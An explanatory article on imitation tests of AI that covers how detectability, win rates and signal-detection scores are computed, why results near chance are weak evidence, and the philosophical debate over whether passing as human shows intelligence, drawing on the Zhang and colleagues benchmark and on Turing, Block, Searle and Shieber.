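# Testing whether AI can pass as human in captions, word association and conversation

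## What an imitation test is and how its result is scored

In an imitation test, a judge looks at an answer and decides whether a person or a machine produced it. The machine does well if the judge cannot tell. Alan Turing described the first version, commonly known as the Turing test, in 1950, using typed conversation. Researchers have since tested much smaller pieces of behaviour, down to a single word, and now use programs as well as people as judges.

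Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 trials of this kind with 1,916 human judges and published the results as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In one trial, the judge sees an image with the caption "a person walking on a dock with an umbrella" and two options, "Human" and "Machine". In another, the judge sees the cue word "memorable", the reply "delightful" and the same two options. The judge picks an option and goes on to the next trial without learning whether the answer was right.

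The witness is the person or machine that produced the answer. In recent studies the machine witness is usually a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next and writes by doing so repeatedly. The prompt is the text a person enters into the model. A persona prompt gives the model a character to play, such as a shy student who types in slang.

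Some judges are programs too, and most of those use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence, and items with similar uses get similar lists. The embedding of "dog" is close to that of "puppy" and far from that of "invoice". Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues turn each caption into a list of 4,096 numbers in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the full manuscript they posted in September 2025. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples where human and machine captions tend to lie in that space. For word association, the classifier needs only the distance between the cue's embedding and the reply's.

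### Choices in the design

The caption and word trials are offline tests, in which the judge sees answers that were already collected and cannot ask anything. In a live test, the judge questions the witness. Zhang and colleagues ran their conversation task both ways. Offline, judges read a conversation of up to 24 messages (48 in a small subset) and labelled each speaker as human or machine. Live, a judge typed questions into a phone app, and one person and one language model replied separately. The difference matters because the offline transcripts contain casual chat about topics such as films or food, in which nobody was trying to work out who was human, whereas a live judge can design every question to expose the machine.

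Live tests have either two or three parties. In a two-party test, the judge questions one witness, who may be human or machine. In a three-party test, the judge questions one human and one machine and must pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, prefer the three-party test because the judge can compare the machine with a real person rather than an imagined one. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so he or she cannot label every witness human.

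The length of a conversation also matters, mostly because it affects what a judge can do. Jones and Bergen's main games lasted at most five minutes, with a median of 8 messages. They then ran a fifteen-minute version, with a median of 22 messages. Their judges were psychology undergraduates and paid online workers, while other studies use laboratory volunteers, AI specialists or language models. Undergraduates who question fellow undergraduates have an advantage because they can ask about the lunch spots on campus.

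Another factor is what judges know about the mix of human and machine answers. Zhang and colleagues did not tell their judges that half the answers came from people. When they did tell judges this in a separate run, the results did not differ significantly. In principle, this information should change how readily a judge says "machine" but not how well the judge tells the two sources apart. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies this idea to language models as judges, using prompts that give the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80 percent. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 percent changes the odds that a text is machine-made from one-to-four to four-to-one. An ideal judge would therefore raise its odds for every text sixteenfold and still rank the texts in the same order.

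Researchers also choose which answers to allow. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judging their teammates could answer "Not sure", and the main accuracy measure leaves those replies out. That is defensible, but the measure then covers only the cases in which people committed to an answer.

### From verdicts to scores

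Every test with one answer per trial yields a two-by-two table. Suppose a judge sees 100 human answers and 100 machine answers:

| Source of the answer | Judge says "human" | Judge says "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 30 |
| Machine | 50 | 50 |

The share of human answers that the judge calls human is p(H|H), here 0.70. The share of machine answers that the judge calls machine is p(M|M), here 0.50. The two kinds of error are p(M|H), a person taken for a machine (0.30), and p(H|M), a machine taken for a person (0.50). Zhang and colleagues condense the table into one number, the imitation detectability:

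$$\text{detectability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(p(H|H) + p(M|M)\big)$$

For this judge it is (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60. A judge who correctly identified every machine and every person would score 1.0, and coin-flipping would give 0.5.

A perfect imitator is one that judges call "human" as often as they call real people "human". Zhang and colleagues describe it as bringing both shares to 0.5, but that isn't necessary. If judges call 70 percent of the people and 70 percent of the machines human, detectability is (0.70 + 0.30) / 2, which is also 0.5. A machine's pass rate therefore means little without the human rate. The machine in the table convinced the judge half the time, which could be reported as a pass, but real people convinced the same judge 70 percent of the time.

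In a three-party test the usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{games in which the judge picks the machine}}{\text{all games}}$$

In a three-party test, the judge's accuracy is one minus the machine's win rate. A win rate of 50 percent means that judges did no better than chance at telling the machine from a person, because every game sets the two directly against each other. A 50 percent pass rate in a two-party test is a different result, though news coverage often confuses the two.

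Detectability has a weakness: it mixes how well a judge can see a difference with how the judge prefers to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, pulls these apart. Imagine that every answer gives the judge an impression of machine-likeness somewhere on a scale. Human answers produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions, and machine answers produce another, perhaps a little further along. The judge sets a threshold and says "machine" to whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two bells in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If "machine" counts as the signal to detect, then

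$$d' = z\big(p(M|M)\big) - z\big(p(M|H)\big)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,z\big(p(M|M)\big) + z\big(p(M|H)\big)\,\big]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.30) is about −0.52. For the judge in the table, d′ is 0 − (−0.52), or about 0.52. That is a weak but real ability to separate the sources. The criterion is about +0.26, and with this convention a positive value means a lean towards "human".

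In a three-party test, or an offline test with two answers side by side, the judge has to pick one of the pair, so they cannot lean towards answering "human", but they can still favour one position. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges two answers to the same question about a short story, one from a person and one from a GPT model. When GPT-4 acted as judge, it picked the first answer far too often. The same formula for d′ also gives a figure about 1.4 times larger in paired designs because the judge sees both answers, so d′ values from paired and unpaired designs should not be compared without correction.

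Even the wording of the question can shift sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues gave people the same pairs of answers and asked some to find the AI's answer and others to find the human's, two tasks that are logically identical. With GPT-5 as the witness, d′ was 0.77 for the people looking for the AI and only 0.27 for those looking for the human.

### Judges who produce the same score for different reasons

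A judge who says "human" to everything gets every human answer right and every machine answer wrong, so detectability is (1.0 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the score of a perfect imitator. The machine would get this score even if it printed random letters. The table compares several invented judges, each with 100 answers from either source.

| Judge | Human answers called "human" | Machine answers called "human" | Detectability | d′ | c |
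|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge worked out above | 70 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| Trusting but perceptive | 95 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.97 | +1.16 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "human" | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | +2.58 |
| Reads the cues backwards | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0 |

(Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z. For the judge who always says "human", the figures rest on the standard correction, which adds half a case to the count and one to the total.)

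The first two rows share a detectability of 0.60, even though the second judge is nearly twice as sensitive, because that judge calls almost everyone human. The coin-flipper and the judge who always says "human" differ only in c. That is why a careful study prints the whole table of verdicts. Zhang and colleagues do so, and they warn about this case. Their judges said "human" to between 58 and 67 percent of human answers in the three language tasks, and to 53 or 54 percent of machine answers. These rates are far from saying "human" every time, but they show a mild lean that way, since half the answers came from machines and the judges called roughly 56 to 61 percent of all answers human.

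Less complete reports are harder to interpret. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The chatbots may have been unable to tell the difference, or they may have called nearly everyone human, in which case the low number reflects their criterion for calling someone human. Only their verdicts on the human participants can show which explanation is right.

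Separating d′ from c also shows whether training makes people better at spotting AI or only makes them answer "AI" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on spotting AI-generated pictures that used 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, which could easily have had only the second effect. d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved by a small and non-significant 0.12 towards "AI", so the analysts had mostly become better at telling the two kinds of picture apart.

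The last row of the table, a score reliably below chance, means that judges detect a difference but read it the wrong way round. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would be a good detector. Zhang and colleagues give the range of detectability as 0.5 to 1.0, but the formula allows values below 0.5. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the human answer, for example, its d′ was −1.11. GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, yet as a judge it labeled longer answers as human. When the task was to find the AI answer, it used the same cue correctly.

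Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o produce answers for all six of their tasks and report a detectability "around 0.5" throughout, from 0.44 for naming objects in a picture to 0.56 for predicting where people look. These two scores are equally far from chance. If both gaps are larger than noise, the judges were picking up something in each task, and the lower score does not indicate a better imitation. The same problem arises with a win rate well above 50 percent. Jones and Bergen's strongest witness, GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, won 73 percent of its games, and they concede that on a strict reading a machine that people choose *more* often than a human is not indistinguishable from one.

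Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a judge may fail. The answers may hold no information about their source, in which case no judge could do better, or they may hold information that this judge misses or misuses. A score at chance fits either explanation, but a score below chance rules out the first.

### Why a score near chance is weak evidence

Most claims that a machine has passed take the form "judges did not differ significantly from chance", which means only that the study did not find clear evidence that judges could tell the machine from a human. Suppose a machine wins 50 of 100 three-party games. The 95 percent interval, the range of true win rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 40 to about 60 percent. The result is therefore consistent with both a perfect imitator and a machine that judges identify in six games out of ten. Smaller studies also make it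 easier for a machine to "pass", even though they provide weaker evidence.

In Jones and Bergen's undergraduate sample, the model LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt won 49 of 108 games, or 45 percent. That is not significantly below chance, but the interval runs from roughly 36 to 55 percent, so the model could be losing nearly two games in three. More trials narrow the range. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports 1,999 verdicts on pairs of documents, in which one writer of each pair had seen a warning about AI detection and the other had not. Judges picked the unwarned writer's document as the human-written one 45.9 percent of the time, with an interval from 43.7 to 48.1 percent. With 100 trials, a four-point gap would not be statistically significant, but here the whole interval is below 50 percent. This calculation treats every verdict as independent. The true uncertainty is larger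 when one judge gives many verdicts or many judges see the same document.

One way to make a null result more informative is to include catch trials, which have obvious answers and so show whether judges are paying attention. Zhang and colleagues included captions that consisted of one repeated word, word associations that repeated the cue, and conversations in which a speaker repeated a pattern or recited an exhaustive list. On average, judges called more than 75 percent of these "machine". In the conversation task, judges also had to name the topic of what they had read, and the researchers kept only those who got at least 15 of 20 right.

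These checks rule out wholesale random clicking, though 75 percent is not a high rate for spotting gibberish. If attentive judges always got such trials right and the rest guessed at random, a rate of 75 percent would mean that half the verdicts were guesses, which would lower a true detectability of 0.64 to 0.57. This is a worst case, because the reported rates are above 75 percent and some judges may have reasoned that a bored human typed the nonsense. The catch trials also miss any judge who always says "machine", since that is always the right answer. They are built this way because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is much harder to construct an answer that only a human would give.

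A deliberately weak machine serves a similar purpose in live tests. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and it won only 23 percent of its games, so their judges and format could detect a large difference. A weak machine cannot show whether they could also have detected a small one.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the machine matches people. The researcher first decides how far from 50 percent a win rate may lie and still count as a match, say five points either way, and then has to show that the true rate falls inside that band. Usually, this means the whole 90 percent interval must lie between 45 and 55 percent. Fifty wins in 100 games would fail, because the interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent, but would pass with a band of ten points either way. With the five-point band, even a machine that matches people perfectly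 needs about 860 games for an 80 percent chance of passing, several times more than any one machine played in Jones and Bergen's study. The width of the band is a judgement about how large a difference matters, and the researcher has to fix it before seeing the data because almost any machine would pass with a wide enough band.

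## The case that passing as human is evidence of intelligence

Meeting the strict equivalence standard would show that judges cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's. On the oldest view of imitation tests, it would also show that the machine is intelligent, in the sense that it can think or reason at all, not that it is cleverer than someone else.

### Turing's game and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who must work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, but if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the judge will be wrong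 as often as before. He proposes this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss.

The machine therefore passes if it fools the judge about as often as a man does. If men fool the judge in 40 games out of 100, the machine has to do so in about 40. Some scholars think Turing wanted the machine to imitate a woman specifically. *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor, 2001) defends the usual reading, that the machine imitates a human being. Turing's later remark that a man could play the other part fits that reading better.

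Later in the paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) will play so well that an average judge will have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often mistake this for the pass mark, which would let a machine pass by fooling three judges in ten. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) notes that the organisers of a 2014 event relied on it when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the figure as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion. The prediction failed, and Moor cites the results of the 2000 Loebner contest, a yearly competition for chatbots, as evidence.

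Turing's best reason for taking the game seriously comes from oral examinations, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one. Because each question depends on the last answer, a machine couldn't rely on prepared answers for long.

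Turing adds that we judge other people the same way. Nobody can experience another person's thoughts, so we go by what others say and do. Anyone who accepts that evidence for people but rejects it for machines should explain why the two cases differ.

### Three claims about what a pass shows

Defenders of the test have made claims of very different strength, and the objections to them do not all hit the same one.

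- **Definition:** being intelligent just is being able to pass. Anything that passes is intelligent, and anything that cannot pass is not.
- **Sufficiency:** anything that passes is intelligent, though some intelligent things may fail.
- **Evidence:** a pass makes it more likely that the machine is intelligent, though it could still turn out not to be.

Turing did not define intelligence as the ability to pass as human. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail the test, and replied only that this need not trouble us if a machine does play the imitation game well. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French went further, arguing that a machine that had not lived a human life would be identifiable by its associations.

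The main proponent of treating a pass as evidence of intelligence is the philosopher James Moor. In *An Analysis of the Turing Test*, Moor (1976) argues that the test can provide inductive evidence. We credit other people with thought because it explains what they do, and a machine that passed would give us similar grounds. His critic Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation is that the machine is following a program. Moor held that intelligence explains the performance at least as well. Both explanations can also be true, since a machine could think by running a program.

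*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Moor's reading treats intelligence only as a property that success indicates, although Turing also cared about what intelligence is. This is a fair criticism of Moor's reading, but it does not weaken the evidence. Success can be good evidence of intelligence even if we cannot say what intelligence is, just as a fever is good evidence of infection even to someone who cannot say what an infection is.

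Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence, makes the evidence claim exact:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{intelligent})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not intelligent})}$$

Suppose intelligent machines would pass as human 80 percent of the time and unintelligent ones 5 percent. A pass then multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by 16. If unintelligent machines would pass 40 percent of the time, a pass only doubles those odds. Passing is sufficient for intelligence only if unintelligent machines have no chance of passing. It is evidence of intelligence as long as they are less likely to pass than intelligent ones, and the evidence is stronger when the ratio between the two probabilities is larger.

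In *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter that first appeared in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argues that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He gives the example of a sentence in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Here "they" means the group, but if the verb is changed to "feared", "they" means the committee. Grammar does not settle this, so the reader has to know what committees and marchers usually want. A judge who may ask about anything can test such knowledge at any point.

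Dennett compares this with a quick check of whether a city is great, such as asking if a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch professional sport on the same day. These things do not make a city great, but a city that has them nearly always has the qualities that do. The check stops working if a small town hires some musicians and rents a Rembrandt to pass. Dennett thought unrestricted conversation was far too varied for that kind of cheating to work.

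### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, designs a machine that cheats on that scale. He first strengthens his opponents' position by defining intelligence as the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, since passing once could be luck and an intelligent being might not want to pass. This definition does not depend on the judge's skill at asking questions.

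Block then imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the character consistent, they give the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many words in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its answers comes from the programmers.

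If Block is right, it is false that intelligence can be defined as passing as human. It is also false that passing is sufficient for intelligence, if that is meant as a truth about the concept, because a single conceivable exception refutes either claim. Passing can still be evidence of intelligence, since evidence allows for exceptions, and Block himself says that we normally judge intelligence by performance.

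The program ELIZA picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. If judges are that easy to fool, unintelligent machines will pass fairly often, and passing is weaker evidence of intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes that the table refutes even the stronger claims. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

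### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked alone in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese about a story. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he does understand. Searle concludes that the system answering in Chinese and the system answering in English both pass the test, but only the English one understands anything. He argues that a computer running the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so it would not understand Chinese either.

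The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This answer persuades people who already feel that following such rules cannot produce understanding, but it gives others little reason to agree. Block, for example, holds that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols are intelligent.

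Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding. If intelligence requires understanding, the argument counts against the definition and sufficiency claims, as Block's does. Unlike Block's, it also threatens the evidence claim. If no program can produce understanding just by running, the probability that a computer understands by virtue of its program is zero before any test, and no result can raise it. Someone who rejects the argument gets no reason from it to discount a pass. The argument also doesn't show that such a program would answer new questions badly, since Searle assumes its answers are excellent.

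### A table too large for the universe

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's table is logically possible and asks how little one has to assume to rule it out. He first infers a general ability from a few good answers, then infers from that ability how large the store must be.

The judge's questions are a sample of all the questions anyone could ask. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. The chance that it handles three quarters of *k* lines picked at random is below e^(−k/16). For 100 lines, that is about 1 in 500. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula comes to about 1 in 140 million. The slip is harmless because the true chance is smaller than either figure.

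So a machine that does well on the sample can almost certainly handle a large share of the questions that nobody asked. If it works by lookup, it needs a stored reply for each of them. Questions that carry *n* bits of information can take about 2^*n* different forms, so a store of *S* bits runs out once

$$2^n > S, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > \log_2 S$$

For a store of 10^120 bits, *n* is 120 × 3.32, or about 400 bits. Shieber takes 10^120 as the capacity of the whole universe, based on a principle in physics that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold. In his main worked example, he instead assumes one bit in every cube 10^−35 metres wide, which gives 10^184 bits, and raises this to 10^200 to be safe. English carries roughly one bit per letter, or five per word, and he assumes a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. The table applies the same conversion to several sizes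 of store.

| Size of the store | Bits of questioning that exhaust it | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 bits (a lower estimate for the universe, without gravity) | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| 10^120 bits | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| 10^1200 bits (in case the estimate is wildly wrong) | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |

Shieber rounds the 10^200 case to 670 bits and 140 words, so he is right that less than a minute is enough. But only the judge's words count, because a lookup table needs just one reply to each thing the judge might say. A judge who types 40 words a minute needs two minutes to type 80 words, plus time to read the replies. Covering only half of the possible questions saves just one bit.

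Block anticipated the objection about size. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, and replied that his machine only had to be conceivable. He also suggested shrinking it by using Basic English, which has 850 words. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay that discusses giant lookup tables, counts 7.6 × 10^585 entries for just twenty remarks of ten Basic English words each. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that a tape of any length could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides.

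Block's lookup table shows that passing as human does not logically guarantee intelligence, but Shieber argues that no such table could actually exist, so it does not refute the claim for machines that could. Shieber acknowledges that some other argument against the claim might still succeed. His argument does not answer Searle's Chinese room, because Searle's rules can be as compact as anyone likes.

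### Language models, which are small and learn from human text

LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's tests, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. By the same formula, a lookup table of that size could cover only 43 bits of questions, or about nine words. A model that converses freely for five minutes therefore cannot be looking up whole conversations, so Shieber's reply rules out the possibility that a language model is Block's machine.

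It does not follow that the model is intelligent. Shieber rules out memorisation, but he also needs the premise that anything that replies sensibly without memorising is intelligent, and he does not argue for it. Block attributes a version of this premise to Dennett and doubts it, partly because there may be other ways to cheat. He suggests a hybrid that combines some stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

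Another worry is that a model trained on human text only passes on the intelligence of the people who wrote it. In Block's example, a man looks brilliant playing two chess grandmasters at once, but he is only copying each one's moves to the other board. A model that repeats a pun from its training text deserves no more credit than he does. Yet Block thinks his table is stupid because its processing is so elementary, not just because it echoes people. He allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, whoever built it. By that standard, learning from people doesn't count for or against a model's intelligence, which depends on how the model produces a reply to something new. A conversation gives only indirect evidence of that process.

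The training does change how strongly a pass supports a claim of intelligence. Dennett's argument works best when human-like conversation is a by-product of broad ability. But a language model is trained directly to produce human-like text, much as the small town aims at the three items on the list. A model with patchy abilities could therefore sound human more often than Dennett expected, which would raise the bottom probability in Bayes' rule.

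How far it rises depends on what judges ask. If a judge sends four messages, each drawn from a thousand common openers and follow-ups, there are about a trillion possible conversations, or 40 bits. At 100 characters a reply, a table covering all of them would take about 100 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Shieber's calculation therefore offers much less protection against a lookup table when the conversation is small talk, which is also the kind of conversation with the most examples in human text. The median length of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games was only 8 messages.

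Passing also takes some acting. Wellyanto and colleagues observe that models' success depends strongly on the prompt, and a paragraph of instructions about slang and shyness can hardly make a model much more intelligent. Turing expected some of this, since he thought a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the witness pauses for thirty seconds and then gets a sum wrong by 100. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford later attacked imitation as a goal for AI research altogether.

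### What the argument requires of a test

The arguments of Turing, Dennett and Shieber all depend on the judge being free to choose the questions and follow up on the answers. A word-association test with 100,000 possible cues carries only 17 bits, and a table of replies would fit easily on a phone. Transcripts do not help much either, because, as Shieber points out, a third party who reads a successful conversation cannot know whether the judge kept to subjects the machine was ready for. On this view, a detectability of 0.5 for captions, single words or finished chats is very weak evidence of intelligence, however many trials are run.

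The judge also has to be trying to catch the machine. Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled for long anyone who set out to explore its limits. This requirement is in tension with Turing's instruction, in a 1952 radio discussion, that the judges should not be experts on machines. Non-experts can still ask unexpected questions, but only if they are motivated to. Turing also wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to meet a real person, so that its members could not just answer "machine" every time.

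A lookup table can't hold replies to everything a judge might type in two minutes, but cleverer shortcuts may take longer to expose. Turing set no time limit for the game itself, and when Temtsin and colleagues ran it without one, only one judge in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human.

Finally, the witness must have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge correctly concludes that they are talking to an intelligent being, but that being is the other judge.

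## The case for measuring human-likeness as a trait of its own

Zhang and colleagues treat human-likeness as something worth measuring in its own right, one task at a time. They take no side on whether imitation tests measure intelligence, and do not dispute that verdicts on captions or single words are weak evidence of it. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues took the same position in the first version of the study, *Human or Machine?* (2022).

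The case for measuring human-likeness separately is practical. People increasingly need to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, for example when they read news before an election or get a message asking for their bank details. A fraudulent message does harm whether or not the program that wrote it can think. Imitation can also be useful, as when a program has to reproduce an expert's decisions.

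People's impressions don't help them much in telling humans from machines. In the offline conversation task, judges called 66 percent of the human speakers and 53 percent of the machines human. A person was therefore only about 1.25 times as likely as a machine to be judged human (0.66 / 0.53). Suppose someone believes that half the accounts on a website are machines, reads one account's messages and decides that it is human. The chance that it really is human rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

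Detectability also gives the two kinds of error the same weight, even though one can do much more harm. Someone who mistakes a scammer's program for a person may lose their savings, while the opposite mistake may only lead them to be rude to someone.

### Being right and being human-like

Most tests of AI compare a program's answers with a list of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure how well the program imitates people. For example, if people mistake a mostly hidden dog in a photo for a wolf and a machine does too, the machine is wrong but has imitated people well. They also describe a striking photo that GPT-4 captioned accurately but not as people did, because it left out some of what they found striking.

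Many tasks have no single correct answer. Shown a picture of a railway and asked for three words, a person typed "track, train, tree", while Amazon's image-recognition service returned "train, transportation, vehicle". Nothing in the second list is false, but few people would look at a train and type "transportation".

Even when each question has one correct answer, a person and a machine can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly, they may get the same 20 wrong or two entirely different sets of 20. If each labels 98 correctly, their answers can differ on at most four pictures. Measuring human-likeness separately from accuracy therefore matters most for hard or ambiguous material.

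The 2021 paper *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* found that the best image-recognition models were more accurate than people on most of its sets of unusual or distorted pictures, yet models and people still made different errors. Most models made similar mistakes to one another, even when their training had been very different. In many cases, models' errors were closer to people's after training on ten to a thousand times as many images.

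This evidence concerns how closely machines resemble people, which an imitation test doesn't quite measure. Judges in such a test compare an answer with their idea of a human answer, and that idea can be wrong. For example, a judge who sees the half-hidden animal and the word "wolf" may realise that it is a dog and conclude that a machine made the mistake. The machine would then fail the test even though it answered as people do.

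The judges' idea of how human eye movements look was wrong, or at least very vague. Zhang and colleagues took the path of a person's gaze over one picture and laid it over a different picture. Judges were right only 50 percent of the time on these trials, though they caught cruder fakes, such as a single random point repeated over and over, 82 percent of the time. A score near chance in this task is therefore poor evidence that a program looks where people look. Human and machine gaze did differ, because a simple automated detector classified about 80 percent of the paths correctly from only the coordinates of the first ten points.

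### The shared design of the six tasks

Besides captioning, word association and conversation, the benchmark has three vision tasks: naming the main colour of a picture, naming three things in it, and predicting where on it people will look.

The procedure is much the same for all six tasks. The researchers collect answers from people and from programs, then recruit a separate group of people as judges. Half of the answers the judges see come from people. The rest come from the programs entered for that task, each with an equal chance of selection, and the order is random. In every task, the judges make the same forced choice without feedback, with catch trials mixed in.

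Most judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers worried that these workers might judge carelessly, so they repeated the tests in their laboratory. The results were similar, though laboratory judges were slightly more accurate on conversations. Judges' gender and education made no significant difference in any task, but expertise in AI helped. Most judges were about the same age, so the results are not broken down by age. This leaves open whether older or younger people are easier to fool, which matters because the study was motivated partly by fraud. The Mechanical Turk workers had also completed at least 1,000 approved jobs, so they were probably more used to odd online tasks than the average target of a scam.

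Because every program in a task has an equal share of the machine trials, the overall score depends on which programs the researchers chose. In the object-naming task, Facebook's Detectron fooled judges 49 percent of the time and the next best program 35 percent. Adding another weak program would have raised the task's detectability without any change to the existing ones.

The benchmark has grown a great deal since 2022:

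| | First version (November 2022) | Second version | Manuscript of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who supplied answers | 769 | 549 | 636 |
| AI systems that supplied answers | 24 | 26 | 37 |
| Human judges | 896 | 1,126 | 1,916 |
| Automated judges | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests | 21,570 | 25,650 | 72,191 |

The title changed too, from "Turing tests" to "Turing-like tests", to make clear that most of the tasks differ from Turing's game.

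Zhang and colleagues reported a detectability of 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word association and 0.57 for conversation in both the second version and the manuscript of September 2025. The five programs in the main captioning results and the five in word association all date from 2022 or earlier, so these scores describe an older generation of AI. Much of the later work went into additional experiments, including some with newer models, expert judges and judges who received feedback.

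The tests are also spread unevenly across tasks, with 22,680 judgements for captioning and only 2,050 for word association. Half of those 2,050 concern machine answers, or about 200 for each of the five programs. With so few, the share of a program's answers that judges call human is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The total of 72,191 is therefore a poor guide to the precision of any one comparison.

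### One model on all six tasks

Most of the systems did only one or two of the six tasks, and many were built for just one. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether a single general model could imitate people in all six. They chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, and gave it no training or worked examples for any task. For captions, words, colours and objects, they gave it essentially the same instructions as the human participants. For eye movements, they asked it to list 15 points where a typical observer would look and to explain each one.

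GPT-4o's detectability ranged from 0.44 for naming objects to 0.56 for eye movements, so judges could separate it from people by no more than a small margin in any of the six tasks. The specialised programs averaged 0.58 for naming objects and about 0.57 for eye movements, so GPT-4o was much harder to identify than they were when naming objects and about as hard for eye movements.

This is good evidence that passing as human in these short tasks doesn't require a program built for each one. It is weaker evidence that human-likeness is a single trait. If it were, systems that seem human in one task would tend to seem human in the others, and testing that would require giving many systems the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues expect results to change with the topic, the wording of the question and the judge, and they call the number of possible tests "essentially infinite". It may be safer to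 treat human-likeness as a set of separate measurements.

### How independent is imitation from ordinary performance?

Zhang and colleagues report that AI's ability to imitate humans had "minimal correlation" with conventional measures of performance. They conclude that passing as human is an important independent criterion for evaluating AI.

That comparison rests on one task, captioning, and about nine programs. The conventional measures are BLEU and CIDEr, which score a caption by how many words and phrases it shares with captions that people wrote for the same picture. The researchers point to pairs of programs in which the one with the higher captioning score is the worse imitator. For example, GIT scores higher than BLIP but is worse at imitating people.

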